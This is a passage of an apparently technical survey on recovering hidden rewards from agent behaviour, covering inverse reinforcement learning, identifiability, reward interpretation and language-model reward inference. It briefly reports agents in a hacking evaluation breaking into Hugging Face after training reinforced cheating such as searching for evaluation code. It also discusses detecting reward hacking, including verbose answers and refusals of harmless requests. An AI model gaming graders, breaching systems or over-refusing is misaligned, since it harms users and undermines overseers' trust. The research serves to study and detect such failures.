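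Preferring the simplest explanation would probably not lead to one that people consider reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The three pairs above are nearly as short as any pair could be, because each needs only the policy and a few extra instructions. The reversed pair is about as short as the original. They also argue that a reasonable explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify, for every situation, how far a person's choice falls short of what they want. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

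One could object that this argument would also undermine physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and a good theory can always be replaced with an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens. Yet simplicity seems to be a useful guide in physics. The objection casts some doubt on the claim that reasonable explanations are longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann state as a conjecture and support with informal arguments. The complexity of human biases shows that a reasonable pair is complex, but there may be no simpler way to generate the same behaviour. The objection is weaker against the reversed pair, because "choose the highest value" and "choose the lowest value" are equally short instructions.

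For a trained agent, a better reason to reject the reversed pair is that training selects for behaviour that earns reward, so it would not produce an agent that systematically chose the worst plan for its training reward. This argument relies on knowing how the agent was produced, which we can't learn from its behaviour alone.

Less extreme versions of the problem remain, as with the robot that always turned left in training and keeps taking the long route when the wet patch moves there. If the penalty for a slip is 20 points, this mistake loses it 7 points per trip. If the long route carries a bonus of 4 and slips have no penalty, the robot is right, because the long route is worth 9 points and the short one 8. An observer who sees it drive across the wet floor can conclude either that it has an unexpected goal or that it is bad at pursuing the expected one.

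It is also hard to separate an agent's reward from its beliefs. A penalty of 20 with an expected slip rate of 0.2 affects the robot's choice in the same way as a penalty of 10 with an expected rate of 0.4. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of uncertainty, in which an agent's behaviour only partly determines its model of the world. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that an inferred reward can also include the effects of constraints the observer has left out. If the robot had no key to the short corridor, an observer who didn't know this might infer that it dislikes the corridor.

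Even an agent's inconsistency has more than one explanation. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) proves that a model from economics and one from machine learning produce exactly the same behaviour with suitable settings. In the economic model, the agent always takes the best action, but random payoffs that only it can see affect which action is best. In the machine-learning model, the agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. If the robot took the short route on 27% of its trips, it may have had a good reason each time, or it may just have been varying its behaviour.

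Observers therefore need assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone wants and when someone is being irrational. But in *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) cite a result that when actions are continuous, even a tiny error in the assumed planner can lead to an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

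Schwarzer and colleagues propose learning the connection between behaviour and reward from examples instead of assuming it. Their method trains a model to predict reward from behaviour, using many agents whose rewards are known. For the robot, this would mean training many similar robots on different known rewards. The agents don't need to be competent, but the agent with the hidden reward must come from the same population as the examples.

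This addresses the problem of errors, but it can't separate rewards that produce identical behaviour. Suppose half the example robots that behave like ours had the slip penalty of 20 and half had the bonus of 4. A model trained to minimise squared error would predict the average, a slip penalty of 10 and a bonus of 2. The short route would be worth 6 and the long one 7, so the prediction would fit the behaviour but match neither group's reward.

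Looking inside an agent may help identify its reward when behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging his hand by his confidence. Both explanations fit her action, but they involve different computations. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half.

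This works only if the observer can tell what each part of the procedure represents. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of access: knowing what an agent does in every situation, knowing the algorithm that produces this behavior, and knowing which parts of the algorithm are beliefs or preferences. Getting from the second level to the third again requires assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. An engineer who found that the robot's program subtracts 4 from the value of the short route would still have to work out whether the 4 stood for expected damage. If the number rose and fell with a moisture sensor's reading, that would be good evidence that it did.

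### What can stand in for the reward?

If an agent stores accurate Q-values, an explainer who also knows the transition probabilities can recover part of its reward. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S')\big]=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(S',a')\big].$$

An action's average reward is its Q-value minus the value the agent expects to have left afterwards. After one step on the short route, the robot has 9 left to collect, and after one step on the long route it has 6. This is enough to tell the two rewards from the start of this section apart:

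| Hidden reward | First step, short route | First step, long route |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 for a slip | 4 − 9 = −5 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Bonus of 4 for the long route | 8 − 9 = −1 | 9 − 6 = +3 |

The robot's action probabilities are the same in both cases because they depend only on the difference between the Q-values. But the Q-values themselves show that one reward lowers the value of the short route, while the other raises the value of the long route.

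An explainer can also test for causes by changing one of the recovered averages and solving the problem again. If the first step on the short route had a penalty of 3 instead of 5, the robot would take that route.

But the −5 isn't split into labelled parts, so a penalty for damage and a penalty for disturbing people would look the same. The −5 could even include a reward of 20 for slipping and a deduction of 10 for staying upright. The total rewards of whole runs would help, because they and Q-values leave out different information. A clean run over the short route earns 8 and a run with a slip earns −12, which shows that a slip lowers the total reward by 20.

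The method also requires Q-values that satisfy the Bellman equation, and those of real agents often don't. For example, the learning rule HRA gave a total of 7 for walking from the hallway to the loading bay, although the best route is worth only 5. The formula would then give a reward of +2 for a step whose true reward is -1. Mistaken beliefs also cause errors. If a robot overestimates the chance of a slip, the penalty it faces will seem larger than it is. Checking the recovered rewards against any that are known would catch some of these errors.

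Many agents don't store Q-values. A policy network usually outputs only action probabilities. If the noise level is known, an explainer can use these probabilities to work out how strongly the agent prefers one action to another, but not how much reward each action brings.

### What each level of access can answer

Much can still be explained without the reward. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) learns decision trees that describe how doctors choose tests and treatments, using only records of patients and the doctors' actions. The method starts with a single split, such as whether a measurement is above a threshold, and adds splits where they improve predictions on patients held back from training. Because doctors take earlier visits into account, each leaf of the tree also passes a summary of the patient's history to the next visit. Pace and colleagues applied the method to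 decisions about brain scans for 1,625 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, and about antibiotics for 4,222 patients in intensive care.

Such a tree shows which observations lead to a prescription, but not what the doctor hopes to achieve. Each leaf also predicts the patient's next measurements, so the method can show what the doctor probably expects to happen. Nothing in the data establishes that the doctor wants the patient's temperature to fall, though readers will naturally assume it.

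The same is true of simulated outcomes for the robot. An explainer with the robot's policy and a simulator can show that one route takes five dry steps and the other takes two wet steps with a 0.2 chance of a fall. Most people would then conclude that the robot takes the long route to avoid falls, even if it was actually collecting a bonus for that route.

The table lists the least access an explainer needs to answer each question about the robot. Every row except the last assumes that the robot is optimal for the original reward, which has a slip penalty of 20.

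| Question | Least access needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does it usually do? | Recorded behaviour, which a policy tree or a summary can describe | It takes the long route when the short one is wet |
| Which features of the situation would change its choice? | A policy open to queries | A dry floor |
| What would follow from each action? | The policy and a simulator | Five dry steps, or two wet ones and perhaps a fall |
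| How strongly does it prefer the long route? | Q-values, or exact action probabilities and the noise level | By 1 point |
| What does each action earn on average? | Q-values and transition probabilities | −5 for the first step on the short route, −1 on the long one |
| What does a slip cost? | The reward function, or logged rewards that include a slip | 20 |
| Would it still go long if slips cost half as much? | The reward function and transition probabilities | No, the short route would be worth 6 |
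| What did it weigh against what? | Labelled reward components and their Q-values | 4 points of damage against 3 of time |
| Is it really aiming at its training reward? | No access to the reward is enough; this needs tests in new situations | Unknown until someone moves the wet patch |

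## How much of a hidden reward can be recovered from behaviour?

While the floor is wet, a robot that loses 20 for a slip behaves the same way as one that earns a bonus of 4 for taking the long route. If someone dries the floor, the robot with the slip penalty switches to the short route, which is now worth 8, compared with 5 for the long route. The robot with the bonus stays on the long route because the bonus makes it worth 9. An observer who can change an agent's surroundings can therefore learn things about its reward that they could not learn by watching it in the same surroundings, however long they watched. How much they learn depends on which changes they can make and on what they assume about how the agent chooses.

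### Working backwards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Its methods need a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent turns its reward into choices. One common model is maximum causal entropy, in which the agent's policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big].$$

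The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the agent's choice is in a given state, and $\alpha$ sets how much unpredictability counts relative to reward. Such an agent usually takes good actions, sometimes takes worse ones, and tends to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. Skalse and Abate compare it to a traveller who takes a direct train even though a route with several changes would be slightly faster if every connection worked.

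To infer a reward, the observer starts with a guess, works out how an agent with that reward would behave, and adjusts the guess until the recorded behaviour is as probable as possible. Suppose the robot takes the long route on 73% of its trips and $\alpha$ is 1. With no slip penalty, the model predicts the long route on only 5% of trips. Raising the penalty to 20 brings the prediction to 73%. A bonus of 4 for the long route would fit equally well, so the inferred reward depends on which rewards the observer includes in the search.

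### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Drying the floor doesn't settle everything. A robot that gains 20 for slipping and loses 10 for staying upright on the short route also keeps to the long route when the floor is dry. A further experiment, with a floor so slippery that a fall is certain, separates it from the robot with the bonus. Each cell gives the robot's choice, with the values of the short and long routes in that order:

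| Hidden reward | Dry floor | Slip chance 0.2 | Certain slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 for a slip | Short (8, 5) | Long (4, 5) | Long (−12, 5) |
| +4 for the long route | Long (8, 9) | Long (8, 9) | Long (8, 9) |
| +20 for a slip, −10 for staying upright | Long (−2, 5) | Long (4, 5) | Short (28, 5) |

An observer who can finely adjust the chance of slipping can also measure the size of the slip penalty. The robot with the slip penalty changes route when that chance passes 0.15. At that point, a 0.15 chance of slipping lowers the expected return as much as the three extra steps do, so one slip lowers it as much as 20 steps. Each trial can halve the range containing the switching point, so ten trials locate it to within about 0.001.

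This calculation assumes there is no bonus. A robot with a slip penalty of 10 and a bonus of 1.5 would also switch at 0.15. Making the long route two steps longer would separate them, because the original robot would then switch at 0.25 and this one at 0.35. The overall scale of the reward would still be unknown.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that an experimenter who can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions needs only a small number of experiments to recover an optimal agent's reward as fully as behaviour allows. When the experimenter must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

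Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that follow the maximum-entropy model and whose reward depends only on the state and action. Every reward that fits such an agent in one environment has the form

$$R(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S')].$$

The observer knows the action probabilities $\pi$, but $V$ can be any function of the state. Watching the same agent in another environment, or with another discount factor, gives another equation for the same $R$. If the two settings differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour in a task that never ends.

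The "differ enough" condition can fail. Suppose slips happen on the first step of the short route and the robot gets its bonus on the first step of the long one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the long route is then worth 0.63 less than the short one under either reward. The two rewards also agree on the difference in value between the routes at every other discount factor, so the observer would learn nothing about which reward the robot has by changing the discount factor.

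The restriction to states and actions also matters, because without it no change of floor can rule out potential shaping. A slip penalty meets the restriction only if "has just slipped" counts as a state and the robot loses the 20 in that state.

Both results also assume that the agent adapts its policy to each new environment. A robot that had only learned to turn left would still take the long route when the floor was dry, and the observer would wrongly infer that its reward includes a bonus. The method therefore suits agents that plan or are retrained for each environment better than a fixed network in unfamiliar surroundings.

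### What recovered rewards have explained

Observers often can't experiment, for example when the agent is a doctor, but they can still narrow down the reward by restricting in advance what it may contain. *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Jarrett and colleagues, 2021) uses records to estimate what would happen to a patient under each available treatment, given the patient's history. It assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted combination of these predicted outcomes and infers the weights. The weights might show how much control of a disease a doctor would give up to avoid side effects, which a decision tree of the doctor's prescriptions would not show.

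The method was tested on simulated and real medical data. The weights can be checked only in the simulations, because nobody knows the true weights of real doctors. The results also depend heavily on which outcomes the method is allowed to consider. If the list contained only slips and steps, the method would explain the robot's choice by a slip penalty even if the robot was really earning the bonus.

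Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use inverse reinforcement learning to explain a trained model that summarises news articles. The model's training reward was ROUGE, which measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. They train a discriminator network to tell the model's summaries from those of a novice, while the novice learns from the discriminator's scores to write more like the model. They then treat the scores as the model's reward and average them by part of speech. Possessive words such as "whose" and "their" score highest and singular nouns rank eighth, so Xie and colleagues conclude that the model prefers pronouns to nouns.

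This explanation is doubtful. The novice scored only 14.21 on one version of ROUGE, against 42.80 for the original model, so the discriminator's scores had not taught it to summarise well. ROUGE also has no term for parts of speech. Xie and colleagues knew the true reward but do not report comparing the recovered one with it. Of the three word properties they examined, the scores depended most on how often a word appeared in the model's own summaries. We would expect this if the discriminator had mainly learned what the model's writing looks like, in which case its scores would describe the model's behaviour without explaining it.

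*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) makes the recovered reward readable by having a language model write it as a Python program. The language model receives states from an expert's runs and from random runs, and drafts several programs. Each program is scored on how well it assigns high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others. The language model then revises promising programs using the states they got wrong, and the best versions go into the next round. In some experiments, the researchers also trained an agent on the best program and used the agent's behaviour to test the program further.

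They tested the method on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as going to a red ball. With eight expert runs per task, the programs learned to separate the expert's states from the others perfectly. Sapora and colleagues then trained new agents on the programs and compared them with agents trained on the true reward, and with agents trained by GAIL, an older method that learns a reward network and here had 2,000 expert runs per task. Some of the success rates were:

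| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Many tasks with one reward | 95% | 31% | 92% |

The matching-door result shows that a program can classify every recorded state correctly and still be a much worse training signal than the true reward. The comparison is also a little unfair to GAIL, whose network had to work from images, while GRACE's programs read a grid that already listed each object's type and colour. On a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers, GRACE did worse than GAIL with 200 expert runs (about 5,900 points at best, against 6,500). Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models have trouble reasoning about so many numbers.

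A program is easy to inspect, but it may not be the agent's real reward. Sapora and colleagues attribute the method's success with so few examples partly to the language model's prior knowledge. That knowledge helps when the hidden reward is sensible. Given recordings of the delivery robot, a language model would probably write a penalty for slipping, for the same reason a person would guess one.

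### When the model of the agent is slightly wrong

All these inferences rest on a behavioural model, and no such model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate work out which errors each common model can tolerate, given unlimited data:

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct |
|---|---|
| Optimal agent | None |
| Boltzmann-rational agent | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight $\alpha$ on entropy |

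If the observer needs only the best policies and not the whole ranking, the real agent can differ much more from the Boltzmann model. The model still works if the agent tries every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often.

Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that any error in either quantity, however small, can put the inferred reward 0.5 away from the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated. The result for the discount factor assumes only that the agent's actions affect what happens next. Both results cover all three models in the table and probably most others that people will propose.

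The delivery robot shows how such a small error can matter. Suppose the chance of a slip is 0.2 but the observer believes it is 0.21. At the observer's rate, a reward of 164 for staying upright on the short route and a penalty of 636 for slipping average −4, which fits the robot's behaviour perfectly. At the real rate they average +4, which makes the short route worth 12, so a robot with this reward would take it.

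Something similar happens if the observer believes the discount factor is 0.99 when it is really 1. Shaping with a potential of 100 in each of the four states along the long route takes 4 points off that route and makes the short one better, although the observer thinks the shaping is harmless.

These are worst cases, and a method that favoured small or simple rewards would be very unlikely to produce 164 and −636. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that a wrong model could cause large errors but that the errors shrank as the model improved. Another theorem shows that tiny errors in the observed policy can also ruin the inference, but its proof depends on rewards very close to zero, which Skalse and Abate consider unlikely in practice.

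Still, the results suggest that developers who want to keep the reward secret could help outside explainers simply by publishing the discount factor. Developers choose this setting before training, often somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to work out afterwards from the agent's behaviour.

### Reading a recovered reward

Inverse reinforcement learning often produces a neural network, so the explainer may just exchange an unreadable policy for an unreadable reward. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, take advantage of the fact that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Among all the shaped versions of a reward, they look for the one that is easiest to read. One of their measures of difficulty is

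$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+|R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)|\big)\big],$$

which is low when most steps have a reward of zero. Another is low when the reward changes little from one step to the next. A small network represents the potential $\Phi$, and training adjusts it to minimise the chosen measure. The method only has to evaluate the original reward, so it doesn't matter how that reward works inside.

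For the delivery robot with the slip penalty, simplifying the reward by the first measure gives 0 for the long route. The short route gets +3 for a clean trip, which happens four times out of five, and −17 for a trip with a slip. This makes the choice between the routes very clear, but the simplified reward no longer shows that the 3 is for saving time, because shaping has merged the step penalties with the reward for delivery.

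Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on simple grid-world rewards that they had deliberately complicated with shaping. It recovered something close to the original reward each time, even when the shaping was random. It did less well on rewards that other algorithms had learned from demonstrations or from comparisons of behaviour. In the grid worlds, these rewards stayed noisy and hard to read. In Mountain Car, the method made the learned rewards clearer, but they were still noisy. Since it had produced clean results from shaped versions of the true reward, the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in what the algorithms had learned, which is useful to know before training an agent on such a reward.

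Examples can also show what a reward function favours. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) pairs a short stretch of behaviour with an alternative that starts from the same state, and gives the average reward for each. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a reader may guess that the reward function penalises swerving. A search selects alternatives that are short, realistic and similar to the original but earn a very different reward. It also favours varied examples and ones that start when the agent's choice matters.

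Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs on a neural network that stood in for a human reader. They trained it on 800 pairs about a learned reward for rescuing people from a burning building, then had it predict the rewards of new stretches of behaviour. Its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.60 at most, so it missed a good deal. It learned much more from pairs found by the best search than from random pairs, and a large difference in reward was the most helpful property. Whether people would learn as much is unknown, and the test covered only one reward function in one environment.

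Comparing rewards over only a few steps can also mislead a reader about the agent's choice. Over its first two steps, the delivery robot earns −2 on the long route, compared with 8 for a clean trip by the short one. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who saw only them would wrongly expect the robot to take the short route.

### Questioning an agent whose reward is hidden

An explainer who has an agent's code can find out what the agent would do in situations that never arose. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a simulated crash. A self-driving car without the right of way enters a junction because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car drives straight on, and they collide.

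Judson and colleagues trained three cars that all make this move. The standard car's reward includes a large penalty for crashing and a bonus for speed. The impatient car's reward counts only speed, and the pathological car gains most of its reward from crashes. An investigator can tell the cars apart with two questions:

| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a different turn signal have made the car stay where it was? | Yes | No | No |
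| If it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn, would it have waited? | No | No | Yes |

The pathological car waits to lure the other one into its path. Judson and colleagues' tool answers questions about the car's behaviour by translating the program's code into logical formulas. A solver then either returns an example of a situation, within a given range, that leads to the behaviour in question or proves that none exists. Questions about the turn signal took about 8 seconds to answer, and questions about a range of positions took two to five minutes.

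The tool never uses the reward. It proves facts about the car's decisions, and the investigator has to infer the car's purpose from them. That was easy here because there were three candidates and their answers differed, but other rewards could produce the same answers. For the delivery robot, a proof that it takes the long route on every possible floor would rule out an optimal robot with only a slip penalty, but it would not distinguish a robot that earns a bonus from one that learned to turn left.

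Sometimes the explainer doesn't need to know the agent's whole reward, only whether it agrees with what a particular person wants. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call an agent aligned if every policy that is best for its reward is also best for the person's. They assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features. Each of the person's preferred choices then sets a condition on the agent's weights. If the person wants the robot to take the long route, with a step cost of $c$ and a slip penalty of $k$, the condition is

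$$0.2k>3c.$$

A tester who can ask for the robot's weights can check this immediately. Brown, Schneider and colleagues prove that efficient exact tests also exist when the tester can query the agent's rewards in particular states, its values, or its preferences between whole runs. When the tester sees only actions, they offer heuristics, such as placing the agent in states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. An agent that fails one of these heuristic tests is misaligned, but one that passes may be misaligned too. For example, the robot with the bonus would pass however many times it crossed the wet floor.

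The exact tests assume that the agent is optimal for the reward it reports. The robot that always turns left would pass if it reported its training reward, even though it doesn't pursue that reward.

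## How are language models explained when their training reward is hidden?

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to imitate existing text and then usually improve it by reinforcement learning, with the prompt as the state and the answer as the action. An answer may earn reward for being correct and helpful or for only seeming so, and few people outside the company that trained the model can check which.

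### Where the reward comes from and who can see it

The reward often comes from a reward model, a second neural network that scores answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers have the language model write two answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Developers train it on these preferences, assuming that people choose between answers by the same exponential rule as a Boltzmann-rational agent.

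Automatic graders can also supply the reward. A program might run tests on code that the model wrote, or compare its answer to a maths problem with the known one. Other graders use a language model to judge the answer. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the reward is the probability that the grading model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is good.

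| Who | What they can usually see |
|---|---|
| Developer | The reward model, graders and training data, and saved versions of the model |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to share |
| Anyone, if the weights are public | The finished model's probabilities, and sometimes those of an earlier version |
| User of a closed model | Its answers |

A reward model has no labelled parts, so even its developer may not know what it rewards. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading public reward models by scoring single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same human preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations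 of "Freedom" highest, a difference nobody could have predicted from the preference data alone.

OpenAI gave a partial account of its rewards after agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced increasingly complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code. This may help explain where the behaviour came from, but it describes only an effect of the reward, not the reward rule that produced it.

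OpenAI also disclosed that its own version of the evaluation's grader didn't check how the agents found each answer. The agents had read the public code and expected the grader to make this check, so many continued the attack for days after they had the answers. Those extra days can therefore be explained by what the agents expected of the grader, but not by the grader OpenAI used.

Outside investigators had less information. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for six days and received over a thousand transcripts, but the earlier incidents in training were outside their scope. They inferred from the agents' behaviour and written reasoning that the main motive for the attack was to understand how the scorer worked.

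### When two models can replace the reward

In one case, an explainer can calculate differences in reward without seeing the reward model. The calculation relies on a penalty that developers often add during training to keep the language model close to its starting version. They add it partly because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from.

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For each prompt, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

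$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best model, define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting the result into the first formula gives

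$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The expectation in the second is a measure of how far $\pi$ is from $\pi_r$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The best model is therefore $\pi_r$. If training reached it, then

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

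An explainer can't calculate $Z(x)$ without knowing the reward, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_r(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right].$$

Rafailov and colleagues used this relationship to train language models on people's preferences without a separate reward model. An explainer can use it in reverse, to infer the hidden reward from a trained model.

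For example, suppose the delivery robot asks a language model which route to take. The reward is 5 for answering "long" and 4 for "short", and $\beta$ is 1. Before training, the model answers "short" 90% of the time.

| Answer | Before training | After training | Log ratio | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Long" | 10% | 23.2% | +0.84 | 5 |
| "Short" | 90% | 76.8% | −0.16 | 4 |

Each log ratio is below the true reward by 4.16, the unknown term for this prompt. The difference between the log ratios is 1, which matches the difference between the true rewards. The trained model still recommends the short route three times out of four because of a preference it had before training, so someone who saw only the trained model would probably think that the reward favoured that route.

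The calculation doesn't split the 1 point into parts, so it could be 4 points for damage minus 3 for time, or a bonus of 1 for saying "long". It also can't compare answers to different prompts, because each prompt has its own unknown term. This term is what remains of potential shaping when the whole answer counts as a single action. If the developer keeps $\beta$ secret, the explainer can still learn which answer earned more and how large one difference is relative to another, but not the size of any difference in points.

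### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula gives a reward for any two models, even if neither was trained from the other. Christian and colleagues used it to calculate the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. Among one-word answers to the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" had the highest reward and "Love" the second lowest. This reward is a way to compare the two models, but neither was trained on it.

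Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum. If the robot's adviser had stopped training when it answered "long" 15% of the time, the formula would give a difference of 0.46 instead of 1. An answer that the model never produced in training might have a high reward and a log ratio near zero. With no drift penalty, the best model gives the highest-scoring answer every time, whether that answer is better by 1 point or by 100.

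The explainer also needs the right starting model. Developers often train in several stages, and an outsider may have only the first and last versions. Suppose there were two stages of reinforcement learning, each with a penalty for drifting from the version before it. If both reached their optimum, the overall log ratio would be

$$\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}$$

plus a term for the prompt. Without the version in between, nobody can separate the two rewards. If one of the stages was imitation of example answers, part of the log ratio doesn't come from a reward at all.

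The log ratio can also be large for tokens that the model almost never writes. If training raises a nonsense token's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its log ratio is 6.9, far above the 0.84 for "long". Christian and colleagues therefore multiply each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. They tested several such scores on a model they had trained to favour ten words about authority, and this one was the best at finding those words. The weighted score shows which changes affect the model's behaviour, but it no longer equals the reward.

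Log ratios can also depend too much on exact wording. Razin and colleagues trained each of six language models twice on the same preferences, once as an ordinary reward model and once so that its log ratios served as the reward. The log ratios were generally worse at ranking answers that the researchers had paraphrased or translated, though they did as well or better on maths and code. Sometimes raising the reward of one answer lowered that of another with the same meaning. These models learned directly from preferences, so the results may not fully apply to models trained by reinforcement learning. Still, anyone checking whether a reward favours an idea should try phrasing it several ways.

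Another of their experiments shows why access to probabilities is better than seeing only answers. They trained a small model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its log ratios ranked the correct route above an incorrect one in 99.3% of new cases, but the model never wrote a correct route itself, so no number of its answers would have revealed what it had learned to favour.

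### Reconstructing a reward from answers

Often, though, an explainer has only the model's answers. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct a reward from a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. They do this to find reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend, for instance by writing longer answers that are no better.

For each prompt, the method takes one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier version. A new network learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score. With enough data, its scores should approach the log ratio from the formula above, again with an unknown term for each prompt. The term is unknown because adding the same number to all five scores doesn't affect the training.

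To test the method, researchers used five known reward models to train versions of the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, then tried to recover each reward. They also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original models.

| Test | Result for the five rewards |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the true reward | 0.81 to 0.89 |
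| Agreement on which of two answers is better | 84% to 88% |
| Overlap between the two rewards' top 10% of answers | 89% to 93% |
| Comparisons won by the new model (50% is a tie) | 46% to 49% |

The paper's introduction reports a correlation of at least 0.89 for every reward, but in its table only one reward reaches that figure.

Beigi and colleagues then break each reconstructed reward score into a sum of contributions from features. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes another network's activity as a short list of active features. They look for features that contribute unusually much to the scores of answers already known to be hacked. For a model that had learned to write too much, they found 22 such features in four groups: wordiness, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. For a model that was too cautious, they found 19, including stock refusals and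 hedging. When a hacked answer was compared with a normal one, the hacked answer had the higher total from these features 86% to 91% of the time.

They also retrained the models to avoid the suspicious features. The best of their four methods cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that the features affect the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the original reward was made of these parts, because any total can be split in many ways.

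Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same model. They argue that they don't need the exact training reward, only one that faithfully explains how training changed the model's behaviour. That seems reasonable for repairing a model, but it wouldn't settle a dispute about what the developer rewarded. The method also needs about 100 to 500 examples of hacked answers, so someone must already have some idea what the hacking looks like.

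An earlier attempt shows how much the choice of examples can matter. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, after training them to write less toxic text. They looked for a reward that scored non-toxic sentences well above toxic ones. The recovered rewards classified 84% and 89% of sentences correctly. When the researchers trained new models on these rewards, the smaller model wrote toxic text about as rarely as with the original reward (6.2% of the time, compared with 6.7%).

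The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate at spotting toxicity than the true reward. A faithful copy would make the same mistakes as the true reward, so the method may have learned what toxicity is from the examples instead of what the training reward favoured.

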